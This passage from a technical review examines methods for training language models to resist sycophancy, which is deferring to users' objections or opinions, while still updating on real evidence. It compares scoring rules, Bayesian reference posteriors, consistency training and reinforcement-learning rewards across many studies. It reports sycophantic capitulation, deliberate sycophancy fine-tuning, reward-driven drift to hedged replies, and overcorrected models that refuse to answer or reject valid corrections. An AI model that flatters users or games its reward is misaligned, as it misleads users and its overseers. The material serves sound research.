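The model that starts at 0.80 should move to 0.50 after an objection with a weight of −1.39. The last column shows how far the average Brier penalty for the same report exceeds the lowest possible average.

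| Probability after the objection | Shift in log odds | Squared log-odds penalty | Extra Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 1.92 | 0.09 |
| 0.70 | −0.54 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | −1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | −3.58 | 4.83 | 0.16 |

On the log-odds scale, the penalty for falling to 0.10 is 6.7 times the penalty for stopping at 0.70, compared with four times under the Brier score. The two penalties differ most for firmly held answers. The log-odds penalty for ignoring a source that is right 70% of the time is 0.72 wherever the model starts. The Brier penalty averages 0.044 if the model starts at 0.60 but only 0.0002 if it starts at 0.99, so outcome scoring gives a very confident model almost no incentive to respond to the source. However, log odds exaggerate small differences near 0 and 1, so the trainer has to cap reports of 0% and 100%.

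This penalty measures only the shift, so it does not penalize a wrong starting probability. The trainer still has to score the model's first reported probability against the answer key or take it from a frozen copy of the model.

Measuring the gap in probability creates a different loophole, because a model can avoid nearly all of the penalty for ignoring an objection by being overconfident from the start. Suppose the penalty is the squared distance between the model's second report and the posterior that follows from its first. If the objection should move the model from 0.999 to 0.996, the penalty for ignoring it is about 0.00001. If the model starts at 0.80, the penalty for ignoring the same objection is 0.09.

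The closest published experiments compare the model's response with a reference posterior, a reference text or other samples from the same model, rather than using this penalty.

### Less noise, but the model learns the target's errors

After the strong objection, outcome scoring gives a reported confidence of 0.50 a higher reward than one of 0.80 only on average, whereas the target penalty does so every time. The target penalty therefore also works with GRPO's usual division by the spread of rewards.

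*SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar, 2026) proves a related result for classifiers. Training on the exact probability of each class leads to the same best model as training on observed labels, but with less noise during training. If a model already gives the correct 0.50, outcome scoring still pushes its report up after each right answer and down after each wrong one, so the report keeps fluctuating, whereas a target of 0.50 leaves it unchanged. The proof assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent the exact probabilities. The advantage shrinks as the targets become noisier, and eventually disappears.

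Training on many examples can average out random errors in the targets, but not systematic ones. If the trainer uses a ratio of 1/2 for every objection whose true ratio is 1/4, the target is 0.67 instead of 0.50, and more training only brings the model closer to 0.67. Training on outcomes would soon do better, provided the model can recognize this kind of objection. The share of right answers among nine disputed ones would estimate the posterior about as accurately, on average, as that target does. A rough target is most useful when there are no outcomes to learn from, as with moral questions.

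In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models with exact targets, which they could calculate because the tasks were simulated puzzles. In one puzzle, the model lifts cups to find a hidden object. If it has lifted two of the four cups and found nothing, the object is equally likely to be under either of the others. The reward compares the model's action with the exact posterior, so guessing "cup 4" at that point earns about −7 wherever the object is, while lifting another cup earns close to zero.

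This training improved all three models on all three sets of puzzles, whereas rewarding final answers made the models worse on average. However, the main version of the training scored only the models' actions, not the beliefs they wrote down, which did not become consistently more accurate. The experiment is good evidence that exact targets can improve decisions, but weaker evidence that they can improve stated probabilities.

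### A reference built from the model's own estimates

Atwell and colleagues derive their target from the model's own probabilities. For a claim X and a piece of evidence E, they prompt the model for the probability of X, and for the probability of E if X is true and if X is false. They use Bayes' rule to calculate the reference posterior from these answers. In a separate prompt, they ask the model for the probability of X given E. The Bayesian error is the difference between that answer and the reference posterior.

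They used 500 cases for each of three tasks: predicting how an unfinished conversation will end, judging whether an action is moral, and judging whether a behaviour is socially acceptable. For the first two, a GPT-5 model wrote the evidence. In one case, the question is whether it was moral for Anna to skip a friend's wedding, and the evidence is that she supports three children and can't take more days off work. For the third task, the evidence is the country where the behaviour takes place.

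Each case appears in three conditions. In the abstract condition, the model has to suppose that E happens. In the third-party condition, a named person believes X because E happens. In the user condition, the prompt uses "I believe" instead of naming someone.

Atwell and colleagues compare the conditions using two metrics. The descriptive metric is the change in the log odds of the model's stated posterior. The total shift is the change from the abstract condition to the user condition, and the part of it between the third-party and user conditions is the effect of the opinion coming from the user. The normative metric is the change in Bayesian error, measured as the root mean square gap from the reference.

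All six untrained models in the comparison shifted towards the user's view. When the researchers asked directly for a percentage, the total shift ranged from 0.15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B, enough to take a probability from 0.50 to 0.76. GPT-4o mini shifted by 0.40, but 0.32 of that also appeared when the opinion was someone else's. Llama 3.2 1B hardly shifted in response to a third party's opinion, so nearly all of its shift depended on the opinion being the user's. Measuring only the total shift would hide this difference.

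The reference posterior accounts for E but not the opinion, and it is the same in all three conditions. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's premise that an opinion is evidence. Suppose people are 1.5 times as likely to say they believe X when it is true as when it is false. If the reference posterior is 0.70, a model should then end at 0.78 after hearing someone say they believe X, but the normative metric would count the extra 0.08 as error.

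The conditions also differ in how certain the evidence is. The abstract prompt tells the model to suppose it knows that E happens. The other two prompts, when they ask directly for a percentage, say only that someone believes X because E happens. A careful model should give less weight to reported evidence, as Jhang's models usually did, so the measured shift may understate the effect of the opinion.

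### Errors in the reference itself

Atwell and colleagues elicited the probabilities in three ways. They asked directly for a percentage, either once or five times with random sampling, or they used a hybrid question that made the model predict how many times out of ten it would say that X is true. The Bayesian error averaged about 0.3 with either direct method and roughly 0.4 with the hybrid. An error of 0.3 is large, equivalent to saying 0.80 when the model's other answers imply 0.50. With a single direct question in the abstract condition, the error ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B.

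Some of this error may come from the reference, which combines three stated numbers that can each be noisy or rounded. In 6.3% of cases the reference was undefined, because the model's numbers implied that the evidence was impossible. On average, another 16.7% of the references were exactly 0 or 1. A trainer who used these references in the squared log-odds penalty would have to discard those cases or cap them.

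### When sycophancy reduces the error

Suppose the reference posterior for X is 0.75, but the model outputs only 0.60 when given the evidence. The user then says they believe X, and the model raises its estimate to 0.70. Its error has fallen from 0.15 to 0.05 because it deferred to the user, not because it assessed the evidence better. If the user had said they believed the opposite, the same deference would have moved the estimate further from 0.75.

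Atwell and colleagues call this a compensatory distortion. With a single direct question, the user's opinion lowered GPT-4o mini's error by 0.104 in cases where the model had updated too little and raised it by 0.097 where it had updated too much. Over all cases the change was only −0.012, so the opinion appears to have had no effect.

The direction of these changes follows largely from how the groups are defined. Each group includes only cases where the opinion raised the model's probability, and a model already above its reference must get worse if it goes higher, so the sizes of the changes are more informative than their signs. The design also makes compensation likely, because the written evidence is meant to support X and the user always believes X. Sycophancy would do more damage if the user opposed the evidence, as is usual when a user disputes a correct answer.

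### Coherent but wrong

A model can have no Bayesian error and still be badly wrong. If it considers an objection equally likely whether its answer is right or wrong, its reference posterior equals its prior, and it can ignore the objection while remaining coherent. If the trainer asked for new likelihoods throughout training, a reward for coherence could even teach the model to avoid penalties by treating every argument as worthless. Atwell and colleagues compute their training targets from the model's initial answers, so the model can't change them during training.

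A wrong prior causes a similar problem, which they address where answer labels exist. They correct the stated priors to match how often the claims are true, then multiply the odds of each posterior by the same factor as the odds of its prior. For the earlier model that says 0.90 but is right 75% of the time, the correction divides the prior odds by 3, from 9 to 3. Dividing the odds of its 0.79 posterior by 3 gives 0.56, the probability that outcome scoring would reward. In their experiments, correcting both the priors and the posteriors reduced the Bayesian error, but correcting the priors alone increased it, because that moved the reference without moving the stated posterior. The method still relies on the model's own likelihoods, so it can't correct the model's misjudgment of an argument.

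### Training on coherent posteriors

Atwell and colleagues used the reference posterior to train Llama 3.2 1B in two ways. One, BayesSFT, is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own best answers. For each task, they selected the 200 posteriors stated by the model in the abstract condition that were closest to the reference, then trained the model to give those numbers in all three conditions. Fine-tuning on an ideal Bayesian's choices, by contrast, takes its training targets from outside the model.

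BayesDPO shows the model two candidate posteriors and marks the one closer to the reference as preferred. This label doesn't capture how much closer it is. If the reference is 0.50, a pair of 0.50 and 0.70 gets the same label as a pair of 0.50 and 0.10, although the squared log-odds penalties for 0.70 and 0.10 are 0.72 and 4.83. The preferred candidate can also depend on whether distance is measured in probability or log odds. If the reference is 0.90, then 0.98 is closer than 0.80 in probability, but 0.80 is closer in log odds.

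The table shows how far each version of the model moved towards the stated opinion, in log odds. The averages come from separate comparisons, so the two parts don't always add up exactly to the total.

| Elicitation and model | Total shift | From a third party's opinion | Added when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question, untrained | 1.161 | −0.042 | 1.163 |
| One direct question, BayesSFT | 0.776 | 0.657 | 0.120 |
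| One direct question, BayesDPO | 0.696 | 0.294 | 0.408 |
| Five samples, untrained | 0.505 | 0.170 | 0.350 |
| Five samples, BayesSFT | 0.774 | 0.564 | 0.217 |
| Five samples, BayesDPO | 0.344 | 0.178 | 0.161 |

BayesDPO reduced the total shift both with a single direct question and with repeated sampling. BayesSFT reduced it with the direct question but increased it with repeated sampling. Breaking down the shift helps explain these conflicting results. With both methods, BayesSFT made the model treat the user more like anyone else but respond much more to a third party's opinion. If that response is a reasonable use of evidence, BayesSFT did fairly well. But its training targets were the same in all three conditions, so a model that had learned them perfectly would have shown no shift.

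Both kinds of training also significantly reduced the Bayesian error with repeated sampling, with and without the opinions. These results are encouraging for a small model, but the way the researchers asked for the probability changed the total shift more than either kind of training did. The untrained model's total shift was 1.161 with one method and 0.505 with the other. The experiment also didn't test how the model responds when someone disputes its answer, because the opinion was in the same prompt as the question.

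In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) found that preference optimization beat imitation by a wider margin. They gave Qwen2.5-7B two-option problems with clues of known reliability, which determined how confident it should be in its first answer. A source then stated its reliability and gave the other answer. As in the earlier latitude experiment, the model should switch only if the source's reliability exceeds the model's confidence in its first answer.

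The untrained model made the right decision 64% of the time. Preference optimization raised this to 84%, averaged over three runs, while supervised fine-tuning on the same target responses lowered it to 50%, possibly because preference pairs show the model both a right and a wrong response, while supervised fine-tuning shows only the right one.

After preference optimization, the model needed a more reliable source to switch when its own answer was firmer, though the reliability it needed was still about 0.1 too high. The skill carried over to reliabilities written as percentages, where 81% of decisions were right, but not to phrases such as "about 3 of 4 comparable cases", where 43% were right. The training rewarded only the choice to keep or switch the answer, so these results can't show whether the model's confidence moved by the right amount.

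### Comparing replies under pressure with replies without it

A target that only discourages changes in confidence can keep a model from updating when it should. Shapira and colleagues found that sycophancy and useful updating depend on partly overlapping model components, so reducing one risks reducing the other. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore measures the two separately, as how often pressure overturns right answers and how often evidence corrects wrong ones.

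Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, put both aims into a reinforcement learning reward. For each question, a model writes an opinion, evidence for it and evidence against it. On universal basic income, the supporting evidence describes a Finnish pilot in which recipients reported greater wellbeing and kept working, and the opposing evidence covers the cost and a study that found people worked less. The user always asserts the original opinion, at one of three levels of pressure: as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate. Each of the 800 questions, which cover mathematics, physics, political science and general opinion, has six prompts, one for each combination of pressure level and evidence set.

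The target is the model's reply to the same question and evidence when no user asserts anything. Mohsin and colleagues use this reply as an anchor without assuming it is correct, so the method works on questions that have no answer key. The anchor switches sides when the evidence does, so the model can't earn a high reward by always defending one position.

A separate language classifier compares each new reply with the anchor. It estimates the probabilities that one text entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. The reward is a weighted sum of five terms based largely on these estimates.

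| Term | How it is calculated | Behaviour it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | 1 minus the probability that the reply contradicts the anchor | Giving in to authority |
| Context fidelity | Probability that the anchor entails the reply | Ignoring the evidence |
| Position consistency | Entailment minus contradiction, only when the evidence opposes the user | Taking no side |
| Generic agreement, subtracted | A flag for hedging phrases, plus the probability that the user's opinion entails the reply | Vagueness and flattery |
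| Factual correctness | Same formula as context fidelity, only for mathematics and physics | Factual errors |

The last term doesn't check the answer against a key, so on factual questions it only gives context fidelity more weight. The agreement penalty is also questionable because it applies even when the evidence supports the user, so a reply that rightly agrees loses some reward.

Early training runs failed because the model drifted towards short, hedged replies, which averaged under 60 tokens by step 400. These replies all earned similar rewards, so GRPO had no differences to learn from. To prevent this, Mohsin and colleagues gave no reward to replies under 60 words, strengthened the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and first fine-tuned the model on replies written without pressure. The fine-tuning alone made results worse. On factual questions, it raised the difference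 between Llama 3.1 8B's replies under low and high pressure from 0.030 to 0.143. Reinforcement learning then brought the difference back to 0.031.

Across seven models, the share of replies in which the model kept its position under pressure rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on opinions. The high starting rates left little room for improvement. The gains were larger on a test by Sharma and colleagues in which the prompt suggests a wrong answer. Five models' sycophancy rates fell by about 16 or 17 percentage points on that test, but remained between 53% and 64%. Sycophancy after "Are you sure?" was already rare, at no more than about 6%, and fell by up to 4 points.

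It is harder to tell whether the models still used evidence well. The main text describes a high context faithfulness score as good, but an appendix describes it as a sign that the model ignores the evidence. In the appendix's validation test, perfectly resistant replies scored 0.001 and fully sycophantic ones scored 0.75. The increases in this score after training are therefore hard to interpret.

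The reward also doesn't directly measure the size of a shift in confidence. A reply that goes from "almost certainly" to "probably" may still count as entailed by the anchor, and the training data doesn't specify whether the evidence warrants a confidence of 0.70 or 0.50. A trainer could use the same crossed design with stated probabilities and compare each one with a target for that evidence.

Yang and Yeung object more generally that training labels don't distinguish a reliable witness from an unreliable one if they depend only on whether a message is bare pressure or reasoned testimony. They tested this by varying how much weight training put on updating. In the table, the model should change its answer in response to the reliable source but not the uninformative source, which is right half the time.

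| Weight on updating | Follows the reliable source | Rejects the uninformative source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 30% |
| 1 | 83% | 3% |
| 2 | 97% | 0% |
| No training | 67% | 52% |

More weight on updating made the model follow both sources, and less weight made it reject both. The untrained model was better at telling them apart. This is a good reason to vary the quality of the evidence during training, which Mohsin and colleagues did not do systematically. However, Yang and Yeung did not test the reward that Mohsin and colleagues used. The objection applies less to Atwell and colleagues, whose target depends on the model's own estimate of the evidence. It does apply to their treatment of opinions, because their target gives opinions no weight, regardless of who holds them.

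### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use the Bayesian Truth Serum as the reward, without an answer key or a reference reply. Dražen Prelec devised this method for surveys whose answers nobody can check. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and an answer scores higher if it is more common than the respondents predicted. In the paper, the respondents are 64 replies that the model generates to the same true-or-false question after a user has stated a view.

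reward = ln(actual share giving this answer / predicted share) − error of the reply's own prediction

The predicted share is the geometric mean of all the predictions, and the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when a reply's prediction matches the actual shares. Suppose 48 of the 64 replies say "true" and every reply predicted that 60% would. The first part of the reward is ln(0.75/0.60), or 0.22, for "true" and ln(0.25/0.40), or −0.47, for "false". The penalty for prediction error is the same for every reply, so training makes "true" more likely.

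This example also shows how the reward can fail. If the model answered "true" in those 48 replies only to please the user, the calculation would be the same, and training would reinforce sycophancy. The theorem rules this out by requiring predictions that already account for how many replies will follow the user.

The theorem also assumes a model of how the replies arise. Each reply has a private signal, drawn independently from the model's honest belief about the question, and all replies share the same prior over what that belief might be. A reply's signal must be informative about the other replies' signals. With some fixed probability, a reply repeats the user's view regardless of its signal. Under these assumptions, Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a large enough group an honest answer gets a higher average reward than a sycophantic one. They don't prove that training reduces sycophancy,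 and an honest answer here is one that reflects what the model believes, which may be false. The theory also assumes that the user's view influences the replies only through sycophancy, so it doesn't cover a user whose opinion is good evidence.

After training on 800 questions, SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, changed 4% of its answers on 100 other questions when the user stated an opinion, down from 23% before training. Its accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%, while its accuracy without it fell by two points. Using the same procedure to reward correct answers gave similar results, so on these questions the label-free reward worked about as well as one that uses an answer key.

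The theory doesn't explain the results very well. With only the first part of the reward, the model collapsed into giving the same answer to everything, which fits the theory because nothing kept the predictions accurate. But rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full reward, even though the prediction reward doesn't depend on which answer a reply gives. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the prompt may be responsible, since it tells the model that surprisingly common answers earn more.

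They also tried related rewards. Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which has a stronger guarantee for small groups, did not reduce sycophancy significantly. Peer Truth Serum, which gives a larger reward for agreement on rarer answers and requires no predictions, worked about as well as the original. They conjecture that the extra reward for rare answers explains these results, but acknowledge that differences in noise between the rewards could too.

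The effect varied across models. On the true-or-false questions, sycophancy did not change significantly in Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B or Gemma 3 4B. In conversations where the user kept pressing, all five trained models held their position for longer on average, and the increase was significant for three of them. However, in some of those conversations a model is rewarded for never changing its answer, and each experiment was run only once. The method used about 80 times as much computation as fine-tuning on labelled examples, and one such fine-tuning method reduced the rate of changed answers to 1%.

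The percentage in each reply is a forecast of how many people would say "true", not the model's confidence in its answer. A model can be sure that a belief is false and still forecast that most people would call it true. Because the reward doesn't measure the model's confidence before and after the user's opinion, it can't distinguish a model that ignored the opinion from one that gave it the right amount of weight and kept its answer.

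## Choosing the challenges a model is trained on

A proper scoring rule rewards the probability that is accurate on average over the training conversations, so the choice of conversations affects what a model learns. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions and the trainer sends it only empty challenges such as "Are you sure?" The model should keep its confidence at 0.80, but training rewards this only if the trainer picks which answers to challenge without regard to whether they are right. The last column of the table shows the average Brier score the model would later get with users who challenge answers at random.

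| Answers the trainer challenges | Best report in training | Brier score with random challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Only right ones | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Only wrong ones | 0 | 0.80 |
| Equal numbers of right and wrong ones | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Any, regardless of correctness | 0.80 | 0.16 |

If a model is right 80% of the time, challenging equal numbers of right and wrong answers means challenging right answers only a quarter as often as wrong ones. "Are you sure?" then has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, as much weight as the conflicting date in the earlier example. The distortion is worse for better models: one that is right 95% of the time would learn to lower its confidence from 0.95 to 0.50 whenever anyone questioned it.

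In general, if the trainer challenges a share r of the right answers and a share w of the wrong ones, the best response to an empty challenge is

log odds after = log odds before + ln(r/w)

The added term is zero only when r equals w. A trainer who still wants equal numbers of right and wrong answers, perhaps because wrong answers are scarce, can compensate by counting each right answer four times in the reward.

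Laban and colleagues suspect that ordinary training data resembles the second row of the table. If users mostly object when a model is wrong, the model learns to give way whenever someone objects. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on synthetic conversations, half of which required it to change its answer. The best version cut the average accuracy loss after a challenge from 9.5 points to 3.8. The even split probably did little harm here because Mistral was right on only about 60% of the test questions. If its accuracy on the training questions was similar, the implied ratio would be 2/3.

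### Keeping the information in the argument

When challenges contain arguments, the best-scoring shift in log odds has two parts:

shift = ln [P(challenge | right) / P(challenge | wrong)] + ln [P(message | challenge, right) / P(message | challenge, wrong)]

A challenge can give a model evidence about its answer both through the choice of which answers to challenge and through what the message says. If only the argument should affect the model's confidence, right and wrong answers must be challenged at the same rate, so that being challenged is not itself evidence that an answer is right or wrong.

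The second part must also be zero for an empty challenge, and a trainer can easily get this wrong. Suppose the trainer sends the conflicting date whenever a critic finds one and "Are you sure?" otherwise. At the earlier rates, the empty challenge goes to 85% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The model would learn to raise its confidence from 0.80 to 0.89 on hearing "Are you sure?" To avoid this, the trainer should choose at random which conversations get empty challenges, before anyone looks for an argument.

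Training the model to give bare disagreement no weight seems the safer default, though it ignores some evidence if real users dispute wrong answers more often than right ones. At the dispute rates used earlier, a bare "I disagree" should lower the model's confidence from 0.80 to 0.73. A trainer who has measured such rates could build them into the data, but they vary between users, and a model trained on the average would lower its confidence even for someone who questions everything.

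A model can have good reason to change its confidence after a challenge that contains no argument, because the challenge can prompt it to think again. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) asked small open models multiple-choice questions and disputed every answer without giving a reason. Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers when it had 96 tokens for its reply, and 43% when it had 1,024. The share of right answers it abandoned rose less, from 8% to 14%.

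The new information came from the model's own reasoning. With long replies, about 660 of every 1,000 first answers were right. The model abandoned about 90 of those and corrected about 147 wrong ones. Leaving aside switches from one wrong answer to another, the first answers it dropped had a 38% chance of being right, and those it kept had a 75% chance. The average across all first answers is still 66%, as it should be after a challenge that carries no information. Penalizing every departure from the first probability would therefore discourage useful rethinking, whereas outcome scoring would reward it.

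The mix of right and wrong initial answers also determines whether changing answers improves accuracy. Lee shows that a challenge raises accuracy only if the model's initial accuracy is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. On one set of science questions, OLMo-2 7B corrected 36.8% of its wrong answers and abandoned 12.8% of its right ones, which puts the threshold at 74%. Its initial accuracy was 76.6%, and it lost 1.2 points. On a training set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the same behaviour would gain 12 points, so a reward for final accuracy would reinforce a habit that lowers accuracy in use.

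### Training in one direction

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, compared one-sided training with a mixture. They had two small models discuss trivia questions for up to four turns. They prompted a model either to persuade with logic, emotion or claims of expertise, or to be stubborn or agreeable. The models generated several alternative replies at each turn, producing a tree of possible conversations. A reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. Pairs of alternative replies with different scores were used as training data for preference optimization.

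Some training pairs rewarded resisting a wrong suggestion, and others rewarded accepting a right one. The researchers trained models on only the first kind, only the second, or equal numbers of both. They call the last method Persuasion-Balanced Training. In half of the test conversations, the model started with a right answer and faced a wrong suggestion. In the other half, it started with a wrong answer and faced a right suggestion. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, averaged over three runs.

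| Training | Right after a wrong suggestion | Right after a correct suggestion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Resist-only training nearly stopped the models from accepting corrections. It didn't improve resistance in the 70B model, perhaps because some runs produced models that refused to answer questions. In the 8B model, as expected, it raised accuracy after wrong suggestions from 27% to 55% and lowered accuracy after correct ones from 59% to 19%.

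This damage would not have shown up in a test that used only challenges without an argument. After the challenge "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the resist-only 70B model lost 0.4 points of accuracy and the balanced one gained 0.2.

However, balanced training may not have taught the model to judge arguments. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict 96% of the balanced 8B model's decisions to switch from only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the suggested one. Including how confident each speaker sounded improved the predictions little. Relying on these probabilities is sensible for this training data, because the persuaders argued for whatever answer they had, so the quality of an argument may have been a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

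Two other papers report similar effects of the mix. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adding examples of right answers that stayed the same made a fine-tuned model too reluctant to change its answers. *Learning to Check* (2024) trained models to mark reasoning steps as right or wrong. Too many right steps in the data made the models approve too readily, and too many wrong ones made them reject right answers. There is still no standard ratio. For audio models, *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) uses three examples of resisting a misleading user for every example of the opposite kind.

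### Rewarding the reasoning

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SMART, a method meant to avoid overcorrection by training the reasoning that leads to an answer. SMART starts from either a right answer that a user disputes or a question that contains a user's false claim, then searches a tree of possible reasoning steps. At the start of each step, it considers the most likely next tokens that together cover 90% of the probability, so it explores more branches when the model is unsure.

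The progress reward for each step is the fall in entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers. The reward for the final answer is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Reinforcement learning then uses both rewards to train the model on the collected reasoning.

The progress reward is poorly suited to proportional updating. On a question with two options, raising confidence in either option from 0.50 to 0.90 lowers the entropy by 0.37. The reward therefore encourages certainty even when the evidence supports only 0.50, and only the final reward depends on whether the answer is correct.

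SMART greatly reduced capitulation, raising the accuracy of three 7B models after a user disputed their answers from between 12% and 18% to between 50% and 60%. To check for overcorrection, Beigi and colleagues had a user tentatively suggest the right answer to 1,000 questions that the models had answered wrongly. The table shows how often the models accepted it.

| Model | Prompt to reason step by step, no training | Supervised anti-sycophancy training | GRPO | SMART |
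|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 75.2% | 35.2% | 47.8% | 72.1% |
| Mistral | 60.9% | 27.4% | 35.9% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 73.3% | 46.7% | 50.2% | 79.6% |

Supervised training on synthetic examples of disagreeing with users' false claims left the models rejecting most valid corrections. The user is also wrong in every SMART training example, so a model that fully exploited this pattern would reject every correction. SMART's models may instead have learned to work through the question again, or training may have stopped well short of the optimum. The comparison doesn't include untrained models without the reasoning prompt, so it can't show whether SMART made the models less willing to accept corrections. Every suggestion in this test was also correct, so a model that accepted anything would score 100%.

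### Training a model to ignore hints

Consistency training doesn't require a set of correct answers. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's reply to a plain question, added a user's preference for a wrong answer to the prompt, and trained the model to give the recorded reply anyway. A second version trained the model's internal activations to match those for the plain question. Both versions made Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash less sycophantic without lowering their accuracy on ordinary questions.

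The training target gives every hint a weight of zero. This is correct for a hint that carries no evidence, but for a hint from the 70% source in the first worked case, it keeps the model's confidence at 0.90 when it should fall to 0.79. Irpan and colleagues warn that models might learn to ignore too much information.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested four versions of consistency training on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers took questions that the models got wrong without help and added a hint naming either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of hint more than half the time. After training, they followed both less often. The drop was about the same for each kind and, if anything, slightly larger for the right hints.

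Two further kinds of target took the hints' correctness into account. One shifted the model's unhinted answer probabilities towards the hint, as if the hint had a fixed chance of being right. The other used the answer key to correct wrong targets when the hint was right. Neither made the models selective, and both mostly weakened the training's effect.

This result is less damning than it sounds, because ignoring the hint was close to the best policy on the training data. The hint was right 20% of the time, slightly worse than a random guess among four options. "I believe the answer is B" also has the same wording whether or not B is right, so Bayes' rule gives it the same weight in both cases, and a model can tell good hints from bad ones only by what it already knows about the question. The training would do harm if the model then ignored hints from reliable sources or hints that came with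 reasons.

Gupta and colleagues point to a possible alternative from Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who used reinforcement learning with hints that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers whether the hint was right or wrong. Their models still performed well when the hint was right. With four options, though, a hint that is right half the time is evidence for the option it names, multiplying that option's odds against each of the others by 3.

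### Rewarding agreement with false claims

A trainer could also make the opposite mistake of rewarding a model for agreeing with users who are wrong. Sahoo (2026) did this deliberately in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* to see whether it would damage calibration. Qwen3-8B received trivia questions, each with a user's wrong answer. A reply earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for disagreeing and earned 0.2 for doing neither, with up to 0.5 more for words such as "definitely".

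Sahoo measured the model's calibration on 1,000 multiple-choice questions after 750 training steps. Its expected calibration error was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model and 0.099 for one fine-tuned on correct answers. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.38 and p = 0.41), so the experiment did not show a collapse, despite the paper's title.

It doesn't show that sycophantic rewards are harmless either. The training may have been too weak, because the original model tended to correct the user and so rarely produced the agreement the reward was meant to reinforce. Sahoo also estimates that detecting a difference this small would take 5,000 to 10,000 test questions. No user stated an opinion in the test, so the test didn't measure the model's confidence after a challenge, where one would expect most of the damage.

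### Building the mix

A better training set would combine right and wrong first answers with empty challenges, weak objections, strong objections and arguments that support the answer. Every combination should occur, or the type of message will reveal whether the answer is right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* trains on both pressure and evidence, but the pressure follows only right answers, and the evidence, given as a reference note, follows only wrong ones. A model could do well on that data by treating any reference note as proof of a mistake.

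But the combinations shouldn't be equally common. If strong objections followed the same share of right answers as wrong ones, their likelihood ratio would be 1 and the model would do best to ignore them. A critic who doesn't know the right answers can supply realistic proportions. The table shows a possible set of 1,000 conversations for the model that is right 80% of the time. A random half of the conversations get an empty challenge, and the critic examines the answers in the other half.

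| Message | After right answers | After wrong answers | Probability that training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty challenge | 400 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Strong objection | 60 | 60 | 0.50 |
| Weak objection | 80 | 25 | 0.76 |
| Supporting argument | 260 | 15 | 0.95 |

The supporting arguments keep the model from learning that any second message is bad news.

Trainers often have a language model write the arguments, which can make them uninformative. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses prompts that generate convincing but fabricated support, including an invented paper and author. If the model being trained answered correctly, the support is for a wrong answer, and if it answered incorrectly, the support is for the right one. Using the same format for both cases is useful because the model can't tell them apart by style. But the support is fake in both, so the model gets no practice in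 telling good evidence from bad.

The training challenges should include some fabricated arguments, since real users will send them. Their proportion affects how much the model learns to change its confidence. If the trainer added 80 fabricated objections to right answers and 20 to wrong ones, and the model couldn't distinguish them from the strong objections in the table, the best confidence after either kind would be 0.64 instead of 0.50.

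Tone, length and claimed authority should vary at random, independently of an argument's strength. A trainer could have a model rewrite each argument to be polite or rude, short or long, with or without a claimed credential, without telling it whether the argument is right. Before this training, wording strongly affects how often models change their answers. In the experiments by Laban and colleagues, models changed 24% of their answers after "Are you absolutely certain about that?", 47% when the user claimed a doctorate and disagreed, and 57% after "I don't think so, are you sure?" *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) kept the first answers fixed and varied only the instruction to reconsider. More forceful instructions increased harmful changes more than helpful ones.

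If credentials are assigned to challenges at random, the model learns to ignore claims of expertise. That loses some information, because real experts are right more often, but anyone can claim to have a doctorate. A trainer who wants the model to trust verified experts needs a signal that users can't fake, such as a label supplied by the system.

The position of the message should vary too. When Gupta and colleagues placed every training hint before the question, the training worked much less well on hints at the end of the prompt, after the answer options. Two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints there. Training with hints at several positions extended the effect to the end of the prompt, although in Llama it halved the effect at the start.

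The first answers also have to come from the current model. If training raises its accuracy from 80% to 90%, a fixed set of old answers will keep rewarding a confidence of 0.80 after an empty challenge, when the correct confidence is now 0.90.

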